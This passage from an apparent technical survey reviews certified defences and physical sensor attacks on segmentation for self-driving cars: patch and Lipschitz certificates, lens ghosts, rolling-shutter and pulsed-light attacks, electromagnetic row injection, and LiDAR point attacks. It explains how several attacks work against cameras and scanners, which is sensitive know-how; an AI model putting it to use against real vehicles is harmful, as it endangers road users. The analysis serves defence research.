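The recovery version is meant to keep the correct label despite the patch. It divides the image into vertical strips as wide as the largest patch and makes five copies, each showing every fifth strip and hiding the rest. An inpainting network fills in the hidden parts, and an ordinary segmentation network labels the five completed images. Each strip is visible in only one copy, and a patch can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it can affect at most two copies. If all five copies agree on a pixel,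 at least three will still agree after any such attack, which proves, with no statistical error, that the majority label will not change.

The drawback is that each copy shows only a fifth of the scene. With the transformer network BEiT-B on ADE20K and a patch covering 0.5% of the image, the method certified and correctly labelled 46% of pixels, but clean mIoU fell from 53.1% to 24.9%. Much of the certified area is in large regions. For classes that fill more than a fifth of the images they appear in, such as sky and road, the method certified 41% of the true pixels, compared with an average of 13% over all classes.

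The detection version only has to reveal that a patch has changed a label. It slides a covering strip across the image and fills in the covered part each time, so that every permitted patch is completely hidden in at least one position. The output is still the ordinary network's label map, but the method raises an alert at any pixel where the label from a filled-in version differs from it. The version that hides the patch is the same as it would be without the patch. So if every version matched the ordinary label at a pixel in the clean image, a patch can't change that label without raising an alert.

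For a patch covering 1% of the image, Yatsura and colleagues' detection method certified and correctly labelled 64% of pixels, with an mIoU of 53.1% on clean images. However, it raised false alerts on about 20% of pixels in clean images, which would make it hard to use in a car. Processing the 2,000 validation images on five GPUs took 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or about 11 and 18 seconds of GPU time per image.

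A deployed system receives only an image that may already contain a patch, but *MRCert* (2026) explains why the recovery certificate still works. A unanimous vote on the received image proves that no change inside the patch would alter the label. The clean scene differs from the received image only there, so it would have produced the same label. *MRCert* and *CertMask* (2025) are newer certified patch defences, but they classify whole images.

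### Limiting how fast the output can change

SegCertify's running time comes from segmenting 100 or more copies and testing every pixel. Massena and colleagues avoid both steps by building a network whose output can't change quickly as its input changes. A function is L-Lipschitz if changing the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. Massena and colleagues constrain every layer of a network similar to DeepLabV3 in this way, so L is known in advance.

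A pixel's label changes only if another class overtakes the highest score. The cheapest way to do that is to lower the highest score and raise the second by half the gap each, so the pixel's radius is

$$r_i = \frac{f_{\text{top1}} - f_{\text{top2}}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

The limit applies to the whole output at once, so the attacker has to divide the budget among the pixels. With an l2 budget of ε, changing a set of labels is possible only if

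$$\sum_i r_i^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

The tester finds the largest possible number of changed pixels by sorting the pixels by radius, smallest first, and adding up the squared radii until they reach ε². For example, if every pixel has a radius of 0.001, an attacker with a budget ε of 0.1 can change any one of them, but at most 10,000 together, or about 1% of a 1024 × 1024 image.

On Cityscapes images of that size, the network had a certified accuracy of 81.8% at a budget of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. Each image took about 0.1 seconds, and the bound has no statistical error. SegCertify, running on an unconstrained network, reached 83.1% and 84.8%, but took about a minute per image. With only 60 noisy copies, its certified accuracy dropped to 53% and 39%.

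Massena and colleagues' constrained design is faster but less accurate on clean images. When trained for accuracy, it had a clean mIoU of 51.8%, compared with 64.6% for the same design without constraints. That version's decisions were too fragile to certify usefully, so they trained the certified network for wider gaps between scores, which probably lowers its mIoU further. The method also excludes ordinary transformers such as SegFormer, because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz bound.

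Certified pixel accuracy can also stay high when there is almost no guarantee for pedestrians. Massena and colleagues computed a lower bound on the IoU of the "person" class. The IoU was 47.4% on clean images, and the bound fell to 31.8% at a budget of 0.01 and 3.8% at 0.1, where certified pixel accuracy was still 81.8%. The real worst case may be milder, because the bound assumes that an attacker can produce every output change of the permitted size.

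### Guarantees for random or natural changes

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, certify nearly every pixel, but only against random perturbations, a much weaker threat. They sample perturbations from the permitted set, run the network on each and record how far every class score moves. They then use conformal inference, a statistical method, to turn these samples into a prediction interval for each score. A pixel counts as robust if the interval for its class lies entirely above those for all other classes.

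The next table gives the percentage of Cityscapes pixels that each method could not certify. The adaptive method, from *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), falls back on a broader class when the votes for the exact class are too close.

| Radius | SegCertify | Adaptive method | Conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 0.34 | 26 | 15 | 0.07 |
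| 0.82 | 39 | 28 | 0.08 |

The last column isn't comparable with the other two because it covers random perturbations, whereas an attacker chooses them deliberately. Its guarantee is that, with 99.7% confidence, a new random perturbation leaves all the certified labels unchanged at least 99% of the time. A random perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.82 typically alters each value of a full-size Cityscapes image by less than a tenth of a colour step, so it unsurprisingly has almost no effect. A gradient attack of the same size concentrates on the changes that affect the labels.

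The method has some advantages for other uses because it leaves the network and its clean mIoU unchanged and can handle changes such as darkening selected pixels. It took 3.5 minutes per image on Cityscapes and up to 18 minutes on CamVid, another street dataset.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, keep SegCertify's worst-case proof but change the shape of the noise. They find the 500 images in the dataset most similar to the input and add noise only along the directions in which those images differ. On a dataset of faces, with σ = 0.5, this gave a certified mIoU of 57.4%, compared with 5.4% for ordinary noise. The certificate covers natural variation, such as a slightly wider smile, but along at most 500 directions. Even a 256 × 256 colour image has nearly 200,000 directions, so a gradient attack would almost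 certainly leave the certified region.

Their results also show why a low abstention rate is poor evidence of robustness. When they doubled the ordinary noise to σ = 1, abstentions fell from 40% to 9%, but mIoU fell to 2.1%. The network had assigned the same wrong labels to nearly every noisy copy.

### Certified radii and attackers' budgets

The usual attack budget of 8/255 per value corresponds to an l2 norm of about 79 on a full-size Cityscapes image. SegCertify's largest certified radius on Cityscapes, 0.82, is almost a hundred times smaller. Testers evaluate adversarial training, which offers no proof of robustness, at budgets far larger than any certificate described here covers.

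Attacks with an l2 limit are a fairer comparison, and *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes them alongside the usual ones. With an l2 budget of 0.50, CosPGD cut an undefended DeepLabV3's mIoU to 11% on PASCAL VOC. SegCertify's radius on Cityscapes is larger than that budget, with 77% certified accuracy, but its mIoU at a similar radius was 1% on photographs more like those in PASCAL VOC.

Certificates that count changed pixels also cover only a small number of them. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies road segmentation from a camera image and a depth image by voting over random subsets of their pixels. Even if the vote is unanimous, the certificate holds only when at least half of the subsets contain no changed pixels. If each subset kept 1% of the pixels in each image, the certificate would cover about 68 changed pixels across both images. By comparison, the query attack SegPAR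 changed about 73,000 pixels on Cityscapes.

Patch certificates come closest to covering a realistic attack, because the proof holds for any pattern, printed or pasted. It also covers a small backdoor trigger, because it assumes nothing about how the developer trained the network. But Yatsura and colleagues tested recovery only for patches covering up to 2% of the image and detection for patches up to 5%, while Nesti and colleagues' patches covered up to 9%. The proof also assumes a single patch. Two posters could touch four strips, so recovery would need nine copies of the image instead of five, and each copy would show even less of the scene.

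Attacks outside all these limits include noise of 8/255 over the whole image, large posters close to the camera, and camera attacks that discard rows or add colour stripes across the picture. Demasked Smoothing with horizontal strips could cover one narrow band of lost rows, because its proof then doesn't depend on the patch's width. It could not cover bands scattered over the whole image.

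## Attacks on the camera

Sensor attacks give the attacker much coarser control than digital attacks, because most of them change whole rows or regions of the image rather than single pixel values.

Most of the studies below tested image classification or object detection. They report a semantic segmentation score only for electromagnetic injection, and only on one simple task, finding the drivable part of the road.

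### The lens and its stabiliser

Each glass surface in a lens reflects a little light. Light from a strong source can bounce between the surfaces and reach the sensor in the wrong place, where it forms pale polygons known as ghosts. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector as the source, so that the ghost contained a picture instead of a plain patch. A ghost lies on the line through its source and the image centre, and the ratio of their distances from the centre is fixed. If that ratio is 2, a source 400 pixels to the right of the centre produces a ghost 200 pixels to the left. The attacker can therefore place a ghost over a traffic sign without the projector blocking the camera's view of the sign. Automatic exposure makes the ghost stand out more, because the camera responds to the bright light by darkening the rest of the picture.

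The number of pixels in the ghost falls with the square of the projector's distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter as many. Man and colleagues report success rates of up to 100% at short distances and a sharp decline farther away. They measured image classification and show one example in which an object detector recognised a projected stop sign. They give no segmentation scores.

A simpler attack is to blind the camera with a strong light. *They See Me Rollin'* (Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2021) reports that this usually washes out the area around the light, but leaves much of the remaining image usable in bright surroundings. The faint colour tint elsewhere has little effect on detectors, which rely heavily on edges and fine detail. Blinding is also easy to notice, and in one of the paper's tests, a check that compared consecutive video frames caught every blinding attack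 without false alarms.

Sound can disturb the stabiliser, which senses shaking and moves parts of the camera to cancel it. If sound waves produce a false reading, the stabiliser compensates for movement that isn't there and blurs the picture. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that used ultrasound this way and severely degraded object detection, but it mentions no segmentation result for the attack.

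### Stripes from the rolling shutter

Because a rolling shutter works row by row, a short flash of light reaches only the rows that are collecting light at that moment. The image then has a bright horizontal stripe, and the rest looks normal. The number of rows in the stripe is about

$$N \approx \frac{t_{\text{exp}} + t_{\text{on}}}{\Delta t}$$

where t_exp is the exposure time of one row, t_on the length of the flash and Δt the delay between neighbouring rows. If each row collects light for 10 row delays and the flash lasts 5, the stripe covers about 15 rows. Exposures of neighbouring rows usually overlap, which is why an attacker can't hit a single row. In dim surroundings the camera lengthens the exposure, and the stripes widen.

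Köhler and colleagues produced such stripes on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried. To measure the effect, they recorded stripes in near-darkness and laid them over frames from driving and surveillance videos. Many thin stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones with the same total light. In the strongest setting, the detector SSD missed up to 90% of the objects it had found in the clean frames, and the slower Faster R-CNN missed up to 65%. The overlays do not include the camera's reaction to the added light, so these figures need confirmation on frames captured during an attack. The paper includes an example picture of instance segmentation but no segmentation score.

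The frame comparison that detected every blinding attack detected fewer than 7% of these stripe attacks. A global shutter prevents the stripes by exposing all rows at once, but it makes the camera more expensive and doesn't stop ordinary blinding.

### Pulsed light against exposure fusion

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and fuse them into one picture, so that neither bright nor dark areas lose detail. This technique, temporal high dynamic range (HDR), relies on the lighting staying the same throughout. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) present FLASH, an attack that points a pulsed light at the camera so that the pulses overlap the exposures by unequal amounts. A long exposure usually collects more of the added light than a short one. The fusion step then combines exposures that correspond to different scene brightnesses, and the result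 can be too bright, low in contrast or even very dark.

Domeke and colleagues compared FLASH with a steady light of the same measured brightness and with randomly timed flashes, and found that the response varied widely across seven cameras. On a Wyze security camera, about a third of the frames were at least 80% darker than under either control. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were that much darker than under steady light, and a quarter were that much darker than under random flashes. Three other cameras showed no darkening of that size against either control, and some of their frames became much brighter.

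These rates overstate how much of the original picture disappears, because the tests took place in low light and the control lights brightened the scene. In the published Wyze example, the median brightness was 11 with no added light, 68 under steady light and 9 under FLASH, so the attacked picture was only slightly darker than the unlit scene. With a camera running without HDR, 27% to 30% of frames also lost at least half their brightness, although losses of 80% were much rarer. Fusion therefore probably explains the most extreme failures but not every effect of the pulses.

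A separate test used a parked car running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. With a traffic cone or another target in front of the car, the system's screen normally showed a blocked path, but under FLASH it showed no path. The light was off in the control, so the test can't establish whether the pulse timing mattered or any bright light would have had the same effect. Domeke and colleagues measured brightness, contrast and the displayed path, but not detection or segmentation accuracy. In their simulations, daylight nearly eliminated the effect.

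The proposed defence checks the brightness of each exposure before fusion and drops one that deviates too far. In 756 simulated night-time cases, it found the corrupted exposure every time, with no false rejections, and reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. Every case had three exposures and only the longest was corrupted, so the test did not cover attacks on several exposures at once.

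### How electromagnetic injection makes a purple stripe

The cable that carries raw pixel values from the chip to the ISP can pick up electromagnetic waves like an antenna, and the added voltage flips some of the transmitted bits. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) traced the effect of these errors on a Raspberry Pi computer. The camera sends each row of pixels as a separate data packet. The receiver discards any row with errors it can't correct and writes the next good row in its place, so the ISP receives no sign that a row is missing.

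In a common colour filter mosaic, odd rows alternate between blue and green (B G B G) and even rows between green and red (G R G R). The ISP assigns a colour to each value based only on its position. When one row is lost, every row below it moves up by one, so the ISP assigns the wrong colours to the values in those rows.

A uniform green surface with red 80, green 140 and blue 60 produces the raw values 60, 140, 60, 140 in odd rows and 140, 80, 140, 80 in even rows. In this example, the camera sends eight rows and the attack destroys rows 2 and 5.

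| Position in the image | Row that lands there | Raw values | Filters the ISP assumes | Colour reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60, 140, 60, 140 | B G B G | Correct |
| 2 | 3 | 60, 140, 60, 140 | G R G R | Green 60, red 140 |
| 3 | 4 | 140, 80, 140, 80 | B G B G | Blue 140, green 80 |
| 4 | 6 | 140, 80, 140, 80 | G R G R | Correct |
| 5 | 7 | 60, 140, 60, 140 | B G B G | Correct |
| 6 | 8 | 140, 80, 140, 80 | G R G R | Correct |

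Positions 2 and 3 form the stripe. When the ISP fills in the missing colours from neighbouring values, it gets roughly red 140, green 70 and blue 140, which is purple. The second lost row shifts the pattern again and ends the stripe. The stripe is taller when the two lost rows are farther apart. If only one row is lost, the false colours continue to the bottom of the image.

On a uniform surface, the false red and blue both equal the true green value, and the false green is the average of the true red and blue. Vegetation turns purple and red objects turn green, but grey with equal values in all three channels doesn't change. Losing two neighbouring rows produces no stripe, because the pattern shifts back immediately.

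The picture below the lost rows also moves up. In the example, positions 7 and 8 receive no new data, so they keep what the memory held from an earlier frame. Losing a few rows causes a barely visible shift, but losing many can leave parts of two different frames in one image.

Jiang and colleagues produced stripes on eight commercial camera systems from close range. With a single stripe, the attack succeeded on 83% to 98.5% of images, depending on the object detector. They counted an attack as successful if even one object in the image disappeared, appeared or changed class. They also searched for stripe positions and widths that would hide or change a chosen object, and showed examples that worked on a real camera. To do this outside a laboratory, an attacker would need access to the camera's current image and precise timing. They did not test segmentation.

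Electromagnetic interference can also corrupt an image without losing any rows. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced translucent red, green and blue bands across the picture, probably by disturbing the pixel signals before the chip digitised them. The bands lowered the scores of six object detectors by 4 to 15 points. This paper has no segmentation scores either.

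### Simulating lost rows

Physical attacks require special equipment and take time for every image, so Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) simulate them in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. They delete rows from a raw image, add rows at the bottom to restore its height and then reconstruct the colours. They first identified the rows that real attacks had destroyed in photographs of 100 test pictures, then deleted the same rows from clean raw images.

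On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated and real raw images scored about 0.9, the same as two clean photographs of one picture. Deleting random rows gave only about 0.5. After colour reconstruction, the simulator scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for random rows. The simulator therefore reproduces a stripe well when its position is known, but it can't predict which rows a given signal will destroy.

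The same study provides the closest test of segmentation on physically attacked images. It ran a range of instance segmentation networks on the photographs, and their precision fell as the number of stripes grew. In a further test on simulated images with 1 to 20 randomly placed stripes, the usual precision score for object masks fell from 0.53 to 0.25 for Mask R-CNN but only from 0.60 to 0.54 for RTMDet. These scores count correctly outlined objects, so they can't be converted into the mIoU of a semantic map.

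### The drivable-area result

Zhang and colleagues list five studies of electromagnetic stripes by task, and only the one by Liao and colleagues has a score under segmentation. Liao and colleagues simulated mild (1 to 6 stripes), moderate (7 to 12) and severe (13 to 20) attacks on 10,000 images from BDD100K. They tested three networks that detect vehicles and mark the drivable area at the same time.

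The table gives their results for clear weather. They measured detection with mAP50, a precision score in which a predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Network | Task and score | No attack | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridNets | Drivable area, mIoU | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.790 |
| | Vehicles, mAP50 | 0.755 | 0.647 | 0.439 | 0.250 |
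| A-YOLOM | Drivable area, mIoU | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.843 | 0.791 |
| | Vehicles, mAP50 | 0.796 | 0.696 | 0.474 | 0.291 |
| YOLOP | Drivable area, mIoU | 0.913 | 0.898 | 0.856 | 0.807 |
| | Vehicles, mAP50 | 0.755 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.255 |

Under severe attack, HybridNets lost two-thirds of its detection score but only 13% of its segmentation score. Detection also fell much more than segmentation in the other networks, and in rain, in snow, at night and on different kinds of road. Losses were largest on highways, averaging 71% for detection and 14% for drivable area.

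A modest drop in mIoU does not show that segmentation is safe from this attack, because the mean can hide a large error if it covers two classes, drivable and not drivable. Suppose drivable road fills a fifth of an image and the network misses a third of it but makes no other mistake. The IoU is 0.67 for the road and 0.92 for everything else, so mIoU is still about 0.79. Liao and colleagues also show examples in which a network marked the oncoming lane as drivable or missed much of the correct lane.

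The task is also far easier than labelling 19 classes. Drivable area is usually one large region in a predictable place, and the test does not score pedestrians, poles or traffic signs. Colour may add to the difference, because the colour swap hardly changes asphalt, which is close to grey, but can completely change vegetation, signs and traffic lights. A full street-scene test could show much larger losses, but Liao and colleagues did not run one.

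### How far to trust the simulated stripes

Liao and colleagues' simulation is simpler than the one that deletes raw rows. It swaps values between the colour channels within each stripe of a finished colour image, without shifting rows up or adding data from another frame. A real attack that drops 40 rows would shift the bottom of the raw image by 40 pixels, which could move a small distant object entirely off its true position. The simulation also skips the ISP. Green values in raw data are usually higher than red and blue, so a real stripe might tint a grey road more strongly than a swap in the finished image does.

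Liao and colleagues checked their simulated stripes against 300 real attack images, made from 100 photographs at three severities. They simulated the same number of stripes in the same places and compared how much the real and simulated stripes lowered the scores of about a dozen object detectors. A t-test found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.37 to 0.95. But the check did not cover segmentation, and the photographs came from COCO, a general image collection, rather than from a car.

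A non-significant t-test shows only that the data are consistent with equal averages, not that two attacks are equivalent. If the score losses of 12 detectors have a standard deviation of 8 points in each set, an ordinary t-test will usually find an average difference significant only if it exceeds about 7 points. To demonstrate equivalence, a tester would choose an acceptable difference in advance, say 2 points, and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within 2 points of zero. Zhang and colleagues' checks of their simulator have the same weakness, although their image comparisons provide separate evidence that the stripes look right.

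Liao and colleagues state how many stripes each driving image received but not how they placed them, and they describe no search for damaging positions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the worst case. The targeted examples from Jiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could put a stripe across every distant vehicle might do more damage, but this would require much better control over timing.

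A smaller problem is that the clean and attacked scores come from different images. Liao and colleagues randomly divided each category into four groups, one for each attack severity and one without an attack. In clear weather, each group has more than 1,300 images, so chance is unlikely to explain a 12-point drop. In rain, each group has only about 185, so small differences mean little.

### Defences against electromagnetic injection

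Shielding the cable can reduce interference, but the commercial cameras that Jiang and colleagues attacked still let in enough for the attack to work. Jiang and colleagues also recommend better handling of transmission errors. In principle, a receiver that left a gap for each lost row would keep the colour pattern aligned and confine the damage to that row. Zhang and colleagues cite another method that discards part of the image and preserves at least about 80% of a network's original performance.

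Networks can also be trained to handle the stripes. In the simulation study, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three object detectors on 700 simulated attack images and tested them on another 300. They also fine-tuned the detectors on clean versions of the training images, to separate the benefit of training on stripes from that of extra training. The scores are mAP50.

| Detector | Clean images, original network | Attacked images, original network | Attacked images, tuned on clean images | Attacked images, tuned on stripes |
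|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| YOLOX | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Only DETR improved substantially. Faster R-CNN gained almost as much from training on clean images as on striped ones. The study doesn't report how the tuned networks perform on clean images, so it is unclear whether they lost accuracy there. It also used simulated stripes for both training and testing, so a network could learn details of the simulation that don't occur in a real attack. For segmentation, developers would have to repeat the experiment and move the label maps to match the shifted rows, as Zhang and colleagues did with their bounding boxes.

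A method for detecting the attack itself has stronger evidence, because its developers tested it on real interference. Many sensor chips have some pixels under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to measure the signal level in darkness. These optically black pixels receive no light from the scene but can still pick up electromagnetic interference. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the standard deviation of these pixels' values averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40 with one. Their method raises an alarm when the standard deviation exceeds a threshold set for each type of sensor. On four sensors, the AUC was 0.980 to 0.996, and the check took about a seventh of a millisecond per frame on a Raspberry Pi.

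Most cameras don't give users access to their black pixels, so the team covered ordinary pixels with opaque material. Covered pixels should behave like black pixels, but a test on a camera's own black pixels would be better evidence. For one sensor, when the threshold is set so that the two error rates are equal, the detector misses 2.7% of attacked frames and raises an alarm on 2.7% of clean ones. At 30 frames per second, that is nearly one false alarm every second, so a practical system would have to combine several frames.

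Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attack has almost no chance of going undetected for a full second, by multiplying 2.7% by itself 30 times. This assumes the frames are independent, but a signal that barely disturbs the black pixels in one frame will probably do the same in the next, so the real chance could be far higher. They did not test an attacker who adjusts the signal to stay below the threshold. The alarm also doesn't restore the label map, and it would probably miss attacks that use light, because the opaque cover keeps light off the black pixels.

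### Attacks tuned to one camera's ISP

The image signal processor (ISP) can weaken, amplify or create an adversarial pattern. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) exploit the differences between ISPs by looking for a change to the raw image that makes a classifier fail when one ISP processes the image but not when others do.

Gradient attacks can't pass through a commercial ISP directly, because its workings are secret and it provides no gradients. Phan and colleagues train a neural network to imitate each ISP and use that network's gradients instead. A first imitation produced similar-looking pictures but often failed to guide the attack, so they trained it further on slightly perturbed versions of the images they wanted to attack. PGD then minimises

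$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x)\big)$$

where f is the classifier behind the target ISP, f_i the same classifier behind another ISP, t the false label and λ_i a weight. The first term pushes the target camera towards the false label, and the second keeps the other cameras' predictions unchanged.

Phan and colleagues report a fooling rate of 92% for an attack targeting a chosen image signal processor (ISP). A related attack, tuned to the optics of one lens, reached 90% with patterns displayed in front of the camera. Both figures are for image classification, and the attacker needs the classifier's gradients. Changing the raw data also requires access between the sensor chip and the ISP, but displaying a pattern does not. The same approach could use a segmentation loss, but Phan and colleagues report no such test. A robustness score measured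 with one camera may therefore not hold when the same network is used with another.

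## Attacks on LiDAR segmentation

A LiDAR scanner fires laser pulses in known directions and times their echoes. If an echo arrives after a time Δt, the surface that reflected it is at a distance

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light. An echo after 100 nanoseconds therefore means a surface 15 m away. Each echo gives one 3D point, and a full turn of the scanner gives a point cloud. Kim and Kaur (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception*, point out that the system treats a missing echo as empty space, even when an object has absorbed the pulse.

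### How a network labels the points

PointNet, an early design that many others build on, takes the points directly as input. It computes features for each point, then summarises the scene by taking the largest value of each feature across all points. It combines this summary with each point's own features to label that point. A few points can set those largest values, so adding points in one place can change labels elsewhere.

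Other networks first turn the point cloud into a range image, in which each pixel stores a distance. A pixel's row and column give the vertical and horizontal angles of the laser ray. A common size is 64 × 1024 pixels, so each column covers 0.35°, or about 9 cm at a distance of 15 m. The network then segments the range image much as it would a photograph.

### What an attacker can change

Someone with access to the stored scan can move, add or delete any point. A laser is more restricted. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, list three constraints on injected points:

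- Many scanners keep only the strongest echo on each ray, so a ray can hold one point.
- Points can lie only at the scanner's fixed vertical angles.
- An attacker can reach only part of the horizontal circle.

Moving a point along its ray is physically possible, but moving it sideways usually puts it where the scanner never measures. Sideways shifts can also disappear when software converts the point cloud to a range image, because a small shift often leaves the point in the same pixel. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) reports that attacks designed on 3D points often lose their effect on range-image networks for similar reasons.

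Vulnerability to other digital attacks also depends on the type of network. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that Cylinder3D, which divides the scene into cylindrical cells, was the most vulnerable of the networks it tested. Attacks that moved points were especially effective at causing ground-level points to be mislabeled. Networks that process points directly were more resistant to attacks transferred from other networks.

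### LiDAR-SHIELD's attacks on range images

In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026) built a tool that attacks a network through a small web interface, so testers don't have to install the network inside the tool. For segmentation, it offers PGD and Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square regions and keeps the changes that raise the loss. The table shows mIoU in per cent for LENet, a range-image network, on two street datasets.

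| Attack | Budget | SemanticKITTI | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7 | 52.7 |
| PGD, l2 | 9 | 41.7 | 34.4 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 0.1 | 43.9 | 35.5 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 0.3 | 38.3 | 29.1 |
| PGD, l-infinity | 0.5 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| Square Attack, l-infinity | 0.3 | 19.5 | – |

The PGD scores overstate LENet's robustness. At a budget of 0.3, LENet's mIoU under Square Attack is half its mIoU under PGD, even though Square Attack has no access to the gradients. Gkillas and colleagues describe white-box attacks as an upper bound on the risk, but their own results contradict this. On SemanticPOSS, the PGD score barely changes between budgets of 0.3 and 0.5, which also suggests that the attack is weak.

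The step size probably explains part of this. PGD starts at the clean scan and takes 40 steps, each one-fortieth of the budget, so a value uses the full budget only if all 40 steps move it in the same direction. If ten steps go the other way, it ends at half the budget. The attack also uses an ordinary segmentation loss, without the reweighting that helps attacks on photographs.

With an l2 budget of 6, PGD lowered LENet's score from 64.7% to 46.9%, CENet's from 61.7% to 44.3% and FIDNet's from 60.8% to 44.1%. All three kept about 72% of their clean score, so this test gives no reason to prefer one of them. Kim and Kaur write that point clouds are less susceptible to attack than images. This attack is too weak to show whether they are right, although the PGD scores may seem to support them.

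Gkillas and colleagues give no units for the perturbation budgets. If the unit is metres, a budget of 0.3 allows an attack to move a point by up to 30 cm. If the budget applies to rescaled inputs, which these networks commonly use, the same value could allow a shift of several metres.

### Generating a misleading scan

Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, don't alter an existing scan. They use a diffusion model that turns a label map into a matching range image in 50 steps, and steer it towards images that a segmentation network gets wrong. The first half of the run is left alone so that the scene can take shape. After that, every step adds a nudge of fixed length:

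$$z_{t-1} = z'_{t-1} + s\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}$$

Here z′ is the model's normal next step in its compressed representation of the image, g is the gradient of the segmentation loss, and s sets how strongly g changes that step. Running the model from the same noise without g gives a clean scan for comparison.

The next table gives the relative drop in mIoU, in per cent, over 1,024 generated scans. The attacks use gradients from CENet, and the RangeNet++ results show how well they transfer to another network. The last column measures distance from real scans, so lower values mean more realistic scans. Unattacked generated scans score 106.9.

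| Attack | CENet | RangeNet++ | Distance from real scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, s = 3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 98.6 |
| Diffusion, s = 6 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 108.6 |
| Diffusion, s = 10 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 136.1 |
| FGSM, 0.016 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 109.8 |
| SegPGD, 0.004 | 53.3 | 21.7 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, 0.016 | 91.6 | 60.0 | 107.8 |

SegPGD at 0.016 beats the diffusion attack by Bouras and colleagues at both s = 6 and s = 10 in all three columns, although they emphasise that their attack at s = 6 transfers better than SegPGD at 0.004. The diffusion attack's remaining advantage is visual, because its generated scans are smooth while the strongest FGSM and SegPGD attacks leave visible noise.

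The relative drops are also measured from very low baselines. On the clean generated scans, CENet has an mIoU of only 9.2% and RangeNet++ 18.9%, so a 46.8% drop for CENet is about four percentage points. Results for individual classes are more informative. At s = 6, car IoU fell from 42% to 6% on CENet and from 69% to 31% on RangeNet++.

Even these figures may overstate the networks' errors. The score compares predictions with the original labels, but the perturbations change the geometry of the scene. If they flatten a car until it no longer looks like one, a network that labels the area as road is still marked wrong. Checking whether people still recognise the objects would separate such cases from real errors.

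### Could a laser have produced these scans?

A range image with altered distances still has one point per ray, so it obeys the first two of Guesmi and Shafique's constraints. Producing it at a real scanner would be hard, because the attacker would have to set tens of thousands of echoes separately, all around the vehicle. Range-image networks also usually take each point's coordinates and brightness as inputs. If an attack changes these inputs independently of the distance, the values contradict one another and no laser could produce them. Gkillas and colleagues do not describe a step that keeps the values consistent.

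The diffusion model's scans look like streets, but a real scanner would produce the same scan only if it were in a street with exactly that shape. The scans are therefore more useful for finding a network's weaknesses than for estimating what an attacker could do outdoors.

LiDAR-SHIELD also moves, adds and deletes individual 3D points, but only against object detectors. Deletion is the most realistic of the three, because a real scanner can miss any echo. On the KITTI dataset, deleting the 1.5% of points with the most influence left the detector PointPillars with 57% of its clean score. However, real removal attacks clear whole sectors and can't target single points.

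### Ordinary objects in chosen places

The main physical study of attacks on LiDAR segmentation, *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2021), places real objects in the scene. It searches for locations where almost any small object makes the network mislabel something else. The attacks aimed to make the network label a parked car as ground and the road ahead as vegetation.

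The attacker first records scans of the site from the directions in which the victim might approach. The search then adds small clusters of points to these scans and adjusts their positions to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{seg}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{sem}} + L_{\text{occ}}$$

$$L_{\text{seg}} = \sum_{n} \max\!\Big(0,\; \max_{l \neq l'} f_l(x_n) - f_{l'}(x_n)\Big)$$

For each target point x_n, the segmentation loss measures how far the score of the false label l′ falls below the highest score of any other class. It is zero once the point has the false label, so the search concentrates on points that do not yet have it. The semantic loss compares the network's summary of the scene with its summary of a reference scene, such as a street without a car. The occlusion loss penalises positions hidden behind other objects.

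Each cluster has at most 10 points and is at most 30 cm across. The search randomises each cluster's shape at every step, so the result depends on the position rather than the object. An extra term favours positions where a small placement error does little to weaken the attack. In the black-box version, the attacker only queries the network and uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients.

With five clusters per scene on SemanticKITTI, the black-box attack changed the labels of 82% of car points and 78% of road points on PointNet. On PointASNL, the most robust of the five networks, it changed 62% of car points and 58% of road points. On SqueezeSeg, which uses range images, it changed 77% and 66%, so converting the scan to a range image did not stop this attack. Randomly placed clusters had little effect.

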